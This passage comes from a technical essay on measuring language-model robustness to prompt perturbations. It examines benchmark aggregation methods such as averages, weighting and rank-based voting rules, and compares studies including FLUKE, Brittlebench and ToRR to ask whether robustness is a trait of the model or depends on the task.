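| DeepSeek R1 | 8.40 | 8.09 | 1.06 | 3.50 | 13.0 |

The first column is the plain average of the six tasks. The second averages the four classification tasks and the two generation tasks separately, then takes the mean of the two results. This raises the weight of the generation tasks from a third to a half, and GPT-4o overtakes Llama. Llama has the lowest average flip rate on classification (6.75%) and the highest on generation (8.85%), so giving generation more weight worsens its score. GPT-4o moves ahead of Llama when generation gets about 42% of the weight.

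Neither weighting is more correct in general. FLUKE's designers chose to include four classification tasks, and giving generation a third of the weight has no deeper justification than that choice. Someone choosing a model for a product could base the weights on how often users will need each task and how serious a mistake would be.

For the third column, we divide each flip rate by the five models' average on that task, so a score of 1 is typical. Llama comes last in this column. Its flip rate in maths is nearly twice the average for that task, though it is less than four points above GPT-5's, a gap that hardly affects a plain average across tasks. Scaling gives each task a similar influence on the total, even one like maths, where every model is fairly stable and a few flips can look like a large difference.

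GPT-5 ranks first and Claude second in every column, but each is more stable than the other on three of the six tasks. GPT-5's lead depends heavily on sentiment analysis. Without that task, Claude's plain average is 6.9% and GPT-5's is 7.2%.

The worst-task column shows only each model's result on its worst task. This is useful for someone who can't tolerate a serious failure on any task, but the ceiling on flip rates affects it too. For example, maths is never the worst task, and we can't tell whether that is because the models are more stable there or because they have less room to flip.

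### How much of this is chance?

The averages are based on about 1,700 altered items for each classification task and 1,300 for each generation task. If we treat the items as independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models in the first column is about 0.8 points, which is larger than every gap between adjacent models in that column. GPT-5 is clearly ahead of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, but we can't say much more about its position. Some of the flips by GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 may also be noise.

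Otmakhova and colleagues report an interval beside each task average, such as 6.1% to 17.8% for DeepSeek R1 in pronoun matching. The limits of each interval are averages of the limits for the individual types of change, so the interval is much too wide to be one for the task average.

The classification tasks also had four more types of change than the generation tasks. If we keep only the 13 types that all six tasks share, GPT-5 becomes slightly more stable than Llama on classification (7.3% versus 7.4%). So Llama's lead on classification came from types of change that were not used on the generation tasks. The order in the first two columns stays the same.

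FLUKE's own "all tasks" table ranks DeepSeek R1 second of the five models, with an average of 6.5%, but it ranks last when the six tasks have equal weight. This is partly because many rows of the table leave out entity recognition, where DeepSeek R1 did worst. FLUKE also uses the table to support its statement that reasoning models are more robust overall than the other large models. With equal weights, the two groups are almost the same, averaging 7.5% for the two reasoning models and 7.4% for the other three.

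### Ranks instead of scores

If tasks don't share a scale, one solution is to use only the models' ranking on each task, not their scores. In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) recommend this, arguing that a mean makes little sense when tasks use different metrics, and that rescaling the metrics would still not account for how difficult each task is.

They give an example with three systems and six tasks, in which lower scores are better. System A has the best total, 16.72 against 20.23 for system C. But most of each total comes from one task with scores of 10 to 15, while scores on four of the others are below 3. C is best on three tasks and A on only two. If we rank the systems on each task and add up the ranks, C comes first and A last. Multiplying one task's scores by 100 would greatly change the totals but not the ranks.

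Adding up ranks is known as the Borda count. Colombo and colleagues use it to approximate the Kemeny consensus, the order that disagrees with the individual task rankings on the fewest pairs of models. Finding that order can take too long when there are many models, while adding up ranks is quick.

The two methods often agree about which systems are good. On three established benchmarks, Colombo and colleagues found the same winner by mean score and by ranks, but some lower places differed. On XTREME, a benchmark that covers many languages, the system in third place by mean score was sixth by ranks.

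Ranks also have a weakness, since a small difference counts as much as a large one. In FLUKE's dialogue task, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 rank third, fourth and fifth, with flip rates of 8.2%, 8.3% and 8.4%. The gap between third and fifth is about three flips in 1,700 items. In entity recognition, DeepSeek R1 is only one place behind GPT-5, but the gap is 3.7 points.

With only six tasks, ranks may not give a clear order of the models either. Five of the ten pairs of models are tied, with each model more stable on three tasks. As a result, 14 orders of the five models are equally good by the Kemeny rule. GPT-5 ties with Claude, and Claude ties with Llama, yet GPT-5 beats Llama on four of the six tasks.

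### When another model changes the order

A total based on ranks can also change when models are removed from the comparison, even if every flip rate stays the same. In the table above, GPT-5 has a better mean rank than Claude, 2.33 to 2.50. If we remove Llama and DeepSeek R1 and rerank the remaining three models, Claude leads by 1.67 to 1.83. Claude was last of five in sentiment analysis and is now last of three, so its one bad task adds less to its mean rank. GPT-5's mean rank improves less because it was already ahead of both removed models on most tasks.

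Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this problem with voting. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the models as candidates, and apply a famous result about elections, Arrow's impossibility theorem. Adapted to benchmarks, it concerns methods that use only rankings and have to work for every possible combination of rankings of at least three models. No such method can satisfy all of these conditions:

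- No single task decides the order regardless of the others.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the total.
- The order of two models in the total depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Mean rank fails the third condition, as the example with GPT-5 and Claude shows. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses the win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, which also fails this condition. Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on that benchmark and found that adding models from the other four-fifths to the comparison could considerably change the order of the top fifth.

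Averaging scores avoids this problem, since adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones. But other changes that shouldn't matter can still affect the result. If someone replaces some of a task's gold answers with random ones, the models should keep their order on that task, but the gaps between their scores shrink. The task then has less influence on the average, so the overall order can change. Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use ranks. In both groups, the more the models' relative performance varied between tasks, the more easily such irrelevant changes altered the result.

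They measure this disagreement on a scale where 0 means that every task ranks the models identically and 1 means that the rankings have nothing in common. For n tasks and m models,

diversity = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

where Σ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total of ranks and the average total. In the FLUKE example the totals are 14, 15, 19, 21 and 21, their average is 18, and Σ is 44. With six tasks and five models, the diversity is 0.88. Six completely random orders would give 0.83 on average, so FLUKE's tasks agree about these five models no more than random orders would. One reason may be that the models are too close together for tests of this size. A wider range of models, including some very weak ones, would probably produce more agreement.

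Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Arrow* that Arrow's theorem assumes any combination of rankings is possible, while real rankings often follow a pattern. In one such pattern, called single-peaked, the models can be lined up so that each ranking puts one model first and places the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Deciding each pair of models by majority then gives a consistent order.

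They looked for such patterns in results from MMLU, the exam benchmark, treating measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. That is a minority, but more than one might expect from the theorem alone. When they averaged ranks, adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

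FLUKE's rankings are not single-peaked. In a single-peaked set of rankings, only the two models at the ends of the line can come last, but in FLUKE each of the five models comes last on at least one task. For example, GPT-5 comes last in dialogue and Claude in sentiment analysis. Majority voting is therefore not guaranteed to give a consistent order, and it leaves half the pairs of models tied.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers a set of voting rules as alternatives to the mean. Trying several can show whether a conclusion depends on the rule. But no rule can make up for noisy results or for a choice of tasks that doesn't match how people will use the model.

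### What an average hides

A single total also doesn't show how much the results vary. Zhu and colleagues report an average PDR of 0.25 on SST-2 for TextBugger, a method that adds typos and similar errors to the instruction, with a standard deviation of 0.39. If a quarter of the cases had lost all their accuracy and the rest had lost none, the mean would also be 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The real results may be closer to that than to a uniform loss of a quarter.

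Results for the separate models support this. These are the average PDRs on SST-2 over all seven methods of altering the instruction:

| Model | Average PDR |
|---|---|
| UL2 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.04 |
| ChatGPT | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.24 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.83 |

The mean is 0.26, but it falls to 0.14 without Vicuna. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures don't measure current ones. GPT-4's result isn't quite comparable with the others, because GPT-4 was tested on instructions designed to mislead ChatGPT.

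Missing results can distort an average even more. Zhu and colleagues left Vicuna and Llama 2 out of reading comprehension, translation and maths because their outputs were meaningless. If we average everything in the published table, the models lose 27% on the nine datasets with fixed answer options and 14% on the four where they write text, so they look more robust when writing. But only the first figure includes Vicuna and Llama 2, the two least robust models. The four models with results on all 13 datasets lose 11% with fixed options and 14% when writing, so they are actually less robust on the written tasks.

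The choice of datasets also affects the average. Four of the 13 datasets test whether one sentence follows from another, so that skill gets nearly a third of the weight if each dataset counts equally. For TextBugger, the average PDR is 0.26 with that weighting and 0.24 if each of the eight tasks counts equally. The paper reports 0.21, so it must use some other weighting.

### What to publish beside the total

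Readers can't recover any of this from the total, so an evaluator should publish the following with it:

- the accuracy before and after each perturbation on every task, with gains and losses counted separately
- the accuracy that guessing would give, and the share of outputs that the scorer couldn't use
- the weights and the reason for them, along with the result under at least one other reasonable weighting
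- the worst task and the spread of results across tasks
- the number of items, the noise floor and the types of change that each task received
- for a total based on ranks, the full list of models in the comparison

Publishing the results for each item would be better still, since anyone could then work out a total with their own weights.

A total score also gives developers a target. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses what happens when developers deliberately train a model on a benchmark's own datasets, some of which cost more to train on than others. Under a plain average, they have a reason to start with the task that offers the largest gain for the least effort. For example, Llama 3.1 could overtake Claude in the first column if its flip rate in instruction following fell from 12.2% to 9.9%, with no change on the other five tasks. Someone who saw only the total, and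 not the results for each task, would think the model had become more robust in general when it had improved on only one task.

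## Is robustness a property of the model or of the model on a task?

The evidence so far suggests that robustness is mostly a property of the model on a task. A total score across tasks is based on the opposite assumption, that a model's robustness carries over from one task to another, such as from film reviews to maths problems. If it doesn't carry over, the total is little help in predicting how the model will do on an untested task.

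This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. Psychologists ask it about tests of intelligence or anxiety. Romanou and colleagues cite *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a paper on construct validity in language-model benchmarks, when they complain that benchmark designers often fail to check whether quirks of format distort the results. A robustness score needs the same kind of check. If robustness is a trait, we should find that:

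- models that are more stable than others on some tasks are also more stable on different tasks
- models with equal accuracy can still differ in stability, since otherwise robustness is just another name for accuracy
- different kinds of change, and different ways of measuring their effect, pick out the same models.

### Accuracy predicts consistency

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness is not a trait of the model. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets. IMDB (film reviews) was the easiest, with an average accuracy of 97%, and GPQA (graduate-level science) was the hardest, at 45%. BoolQ, MMLU, RewardBench (judging which response is better) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) fell between them.

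Each item had 24 variants, one for each combination of two prompt wordings, either two or four worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures. The noise settings were no noise, each space replaced with another character such as a tab, and a random string added at both ends. An item counted as robust only if the model gave the same answer to all 24 variants.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in output consistency. The slope was 1.05, so an extra point of accuracy went with about one extra point of consistency. On IMDB, where every model had between 95% and 97% accuracy, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. The researchers conclude that models become robust on a task as they master it, and that robustness may need less separate attention.

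### How much of the link is built into the measure?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare consistency with a chance baseline to show that high consistency isn't just a by-product of high accuracy. If a model gets each variant right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all 24 right with probability p²⁴. That is about 0.29 for p = 0.95 and practically zero for p below 0.8. The models beat this baseline by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 on BoolQ.

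However, the baseline is too easy to beat, because it assumes every item is equally hard. Suppose a model always classifies 90 of 100 film reviews correctly and guesses at random on the other ten, independently for each variant. Its accuracy is 95% and its consistency is 90%, about three times the baseline, even though the wording has no effect on its answers.

If a model always answers some questions correctly and answers the rest at random, its consistency over 24 variants is almost exactly its accuracy corrected for chance, (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is its accuracy and c is the accuracy of random answers. We would therefore expect accuracy and consistency to be closely linked even if all 24 variants had the same wording.

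The real models were a little less consistent than equally accurate models that, on each question, either reliably give the right answer or guess at random. Adding the published gaps to the baselines gives the real models an average consistency of roughly 87% on IMDB and 78% on BoolQ, compared with about 93% and 84% for the hypothetical models.

Part of the link between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic. A model is consistent on an item if it gives the same answer every time, whether right or wrong. The share of items it answers correctly every time can't exceed its accuracy, so a model with 45% accuracy on GPQA can be consistent on more than 45% of items only if it repeats some of its wrong answers.

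Random sampling probably strengthens the link further, because it mostly changes the answers a model is unsure about, and hard datasets have more of those. All variants ran at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6, and each ran only once, so the study has no estimate of how much answers change from sampling alone.

High accuracy does go with high consistency, and someone deploying a model can use that fact. But the 92.4% is weaker evidence about how models respond to rewording than it first appears.

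### Models that break the pattern

The regression covers 54 combinations of model and dataset, but they fall into six clusters. About 87% of the variance in the published accuracies lies between datasets, so the strong fit mainly shows that models are consistent on easy datasets and inconsistent on hard ones. To find out whether models differ, we have to compare them on the same dataset.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report large exceptions. On BoolQ, two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, differ by one point in accuracy, but consistency is 78% for gpt-oss-120b and 56% for gpt-oss-20b. On MMLU, a six-point gap in accuracy comes with a 40% gap in consistency. If the 40% means percentage points, these two comparisons account for nearly half the variance the regression leaves unexplained.

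A less accurate model can also be more consistent. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on BoolQ is 88%, six points lower than gpt-oss-20b's. But Llama 4 Scout beats its chance baseline by 70 points, which puts its consistency at about 75%, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-20b.

The two models differ in how their errors are spread across items. At 94% accuracy, gpt-oss-20b gave about 144 wrong answers out of 2,400 on BoolQ. It was inconsistent on 44 of the 100 items, so it averaged at most about three wrong answers in 24 on each of them. The larger model made about as many errors but was inconsistent on only 22 items. We would expect random sampling to scatter errors thinly, so the smaller model may vary more from run to run rather than be more sensitive to wording. Repeated runs of a single variant would settle this.

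Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions but call the influence of the model comparatively weak. That fairly describes the whole dataset, but it is little help to someone choosing between two models with the same accuracy, who needs to know which one is at 78% and which is at 56%.

### Does stability carry over between table tasks?

The study also uses results from ToRR, an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, in which models answer questions about tables. ToRR has ten datasets, most of them with generated answers. Its robustness score is 1 minus the average gap between a model's best and worst scores on an item. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report a dataset-level correlation of 0.91 between this score and performance.

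They publish full results for two of the datasets, WikiTableQuestions and FinQA, which has financial questions. These are four of the 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier:

| Model | WikiTableQuestions: performance | Robustness | FinQA: performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
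| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions but −0.11 on FinQA. Llama 3.1 8B causes most of that difference, and without it the FinQA correlation is 0.61. This model has the worst performance on FinQA but the best robustness score, because a model that nearly always fails has little room to vary. Mixtral 8x7B and two other models are more robust on the task they are worse at. The link between performance and robustness therefore seems to weaken when a task is very hard for a model, at least by this measure.

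The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two datasets is about 0.75, but for robustness it is only about 0.14. General ability therefore seems to carry over between tasks in a way that robustness doesn't. This is only one pair of datasets, which use different metrics, and many of the robustness scores are close together, so noise may explain part of the low correlation.

### Half of the variance can be a small amount

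Romanou and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They call robustness "a distinct axis of model behavior" that average performance can't reveal. They rely mainly on brittleness, the share of the variance in correctness that comes from changing the prompt.

To see how the split works, let pᵢ be the share of variants under which a model gets item i right, and let a be the average of pᵢ over all items, which is the model's overall accuracy. For a single item, the variance between right and wrong answers is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaging over items gives

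V_prompt = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

V_item = average of (pᵢ − a)²

The two always add up to a(1 − a), the total variance. Here are two imaginary models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% of items | 40% of items |
| Always wrong | none | 40% of items |
| Right half the time | 10% of items | 20% of items |
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% |
| V_prompt | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| V_item | 0.0225 | 0.20 |
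| Brittleness | 53% | 20% |
| Output consistency | 90% | at most 80% |

Model A is unstable on half as many items as model B, but its brittleness is more than twice as high because it makes so few errors that the total variance is tiny. Model A also resembles the coin-tossing model that got 90% on output consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues could correctly cite model A as an example of robustness that comes with mastery, and Romanou and colleagues could correctly cite it as a model whose variance comes mostly from the prompt.

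In the real results, prompt changes account for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The commercial models also have less total variance.

Flip rates make these shares easier to interpret. Two randomly chosen variants of an item disagree on correctness with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average flip rate is about twice V_prompt. A model with 78% accuracy has a total variance of about 0.17. If half of that variance comes from the prompt, about 17% of items flip between two variants. If a quarter does, about 9% flip. Both rates are substantial, but less dramatic than "half the variance" may suggest.

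The two studies also used nearly the same measure. As a secondary measure, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each item's scores across variants, which is the square root of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). They found it tended to be lower on datasets where accuracy was higher. Romanou and colleagues averaged pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) itself, but then divided by the total variance, which also shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%.

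This is why the studies reach opposite conclusions about saturation, the point at which models have nearly mastered a benchmark. One finds that saturation makes models more robust, while the other finds that it leaves sensitivity to the prompt as the main reason results differ. Both can be true if instability falls more slowly than the total variance.

Romanou and colleagues caution that a harsher set of changes would raise every model's brittleness, so the scores are comparable only between models tested on the same set. They also treat the prompt's share as an upper limit, because they ran each variant once and the share includes any random variation between runs.

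### Some weaknesses do carry over

Comparing models with the same original accuracy gives better evidence that robustness is separate from accuracy, because a large prompt share doesn't show this. In the Brittlebench results, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open-weight model, both start at about 78.5% on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. With five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, Claude loses 1.9 points and Qwen loses 16.5.

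This weakness extends beyond one benchmark. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the loss from padding was 0.2 to 4.8 points for Claude and 10.4 to 24.4 for Qwen. So at least one kind of fragility is a property of the model across tasks from school science to logical reasoning. But for word-level changes such as typos, the intervals for all eight models overlap.

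But this fragility is very narrow. Adding five spaces at each end had no effect on Qwen3-8B but lowered the larger Qwen3-32B's score by 5.4 points. Even "robust to padding" is too broad a description for these models. The six benchmarks are also all multiple-choice, so the weakness might not carry over to a task with a different kind of output.

### Are all perturbations just noise?

These results are hard to reconcile with another finding by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, that different perturbations are largely interchangeable and act as arbitrary noise. If that were generally true, it would be more plausible that robustness is a single trait, because any kind of perturbation would measure it equally well.

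They tested whether accuracy depended on the number of worked examples, the prompt template, the temperature and a factor called "prompt variation", which is apparently the added noise. About 70% of the tests found no significant effect. In the rest, the factor explained at most 0.5% of the variance.

Even a useful difference in accuracy explains very little of the variance, because right-or-wrong answers vary so much from item to item. On RewardBench, the published figures imply a gap of at least six points between the best and worst settings of "prompt variation". Claude Opus 4.5 lost about that much in Brittlebench when extra spaces were added, its most damaging change.

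The tests also compare only average accuracy, and two changes can shift that average equally while affecting completely different items. To show that the changes are interchangeable, the researchers would have to check whether both affect the same items.

ToRR gives the claim some independent support, because none of its perturbations or table formats was consistently harder than the others. But both sets of changes are mild and don't change the correct answer. The finding may hold for tabs and paraphrases but not for five quotation marks, and it is even less likely to hold for negation.

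### Splitting the variance in FLUKE

FLUKE covers a wider range of tasks and changes, so it allows another test. The five-model table in the previous section has 30 average flip rates, one for each of five models on six tasks. Otmakhova and colleagues don't publish a split of their variance, but simple arithmetic on their averages gives this one:

| Source of the differences | Share of variance |
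|---|---|
| Between tasks | 72% |
| Between models | 4% |
| Particular combinations of model and task, plus noise | 24% |

The 4% of variance that lies between models is no more than we would expect by chance. If we shuffled the five scores within each task at random, so that no model could have a consistent advantage, about 5% of the variance would still lie between models on average. If robustness were a strong trait, some models would have low flip rates on every task and others high ones, and the share of variance between models would be large.

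All five models are strong, so a wider range might reveal more. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 have results on only the four classification tasks. Across all eight models on those four tasks, 11% of the variance lies between models, compared with 10% from random shuffling. So even with three much older models included, there is hardly any sign of a general trait.

Most of the 24% seems to be real, since sampling error accounts for only about an eighth of it if the items are independent. The rest reflects models being less stable on different tasks. DeepSeek R1, for example, is the least stable of the five models in entity recognition but the second most stable in maths. In Xu and colleagues' agent tests too, a model's relative drop on one benchmark barely predicted its drop on the other.

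The 72% figure doesn't show that 72% of robustness comes from task difficulty, because the tasks also differ in their scoring, their types of change and how much room the models' accuracy leaves for flips. Any of these could create differences between tasks even if models coped with the wording equally well on every task. The comparison with random shuffling is safer because shuffling leaves each task's average unchanged. However, a task on which the models differ widely, such as entity recognition, still counts for more than one on which they differ little.

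With only six tasks, the split also doesn't rule out that robustness is, to a small degree, a property of the model. GPT-5 has the lowest flip rate on three of the six, which may reflect a pattern or chance.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The three studies define robustness differently and test it on different material:

| | Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Romanou and colleagues | Otmakhova and colleagues |
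|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as unstable | Any difference in the answer across 24 variants | Correctness that varies between variants, as a share of total variance | Correctness that differs between the original and a rewrite |
| Changes | Paraphrased prompts, added noise, worked examples, temperature | Typos, spacing, padding, added text, paraphrase | Small rewrites, including negation and dialect |
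| Tasks | Six classification datasets, from very easy to very hard, plus table reasoning | Six multiple-choice benchmarks, plus maths and code | Four classification tasks, maths and instruction following |

Taking this into account resolves much of the disagreement. When datasets differ greatly in difficulty and the changes are mild, accuracy is a good guide to how often a model's answers will stay the same. Consistent with this, the most accurate models in Brittlebench also tend to have lower total variance. But accuracy is a poor guide to which of two equally good models will be less affected by a particular change, as the examples of the quotation marks and the two OpenAI models show.

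Accuracy is an even less reliable guide to robustness when the change affects the right answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only changes that preserve meaning, and they warn against extending their conclusions to other kinds of change. On FLUKE's maths problems, the models were steady under typos but did worse when a "not" was added.

The evidence for the link with accuracy lacks recent closed models, which many readers would most want covered. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left closed models out of their own experiments because of the cost, and the closed models in ToRR date from 2024. The suggestion that models are already reliable enough to deploy on older, easier tasks depends on how much reliability the job requires. On IMDB, the easiest of the six datasets, between 6% and 19% of reviews received more than one answer across the 24 variants, depending on the model. That may be acceptable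 for summarizing opinions about films, but not for deciding which insurance claims need a second look.

A study designed to settle the question would apply the same changes to a wide range of tasks, run every variant several times, and include groups of models with nearly equal accuracy on each task. If the same models were more robust than others of similar accuracy on most tasks, it would be reasonable to call robustness a property of the model. The three studies don't rule out this result, but the two comparisons closest to this design, FLUKE's averages and the pair of table datasets, give little reason to expect it.
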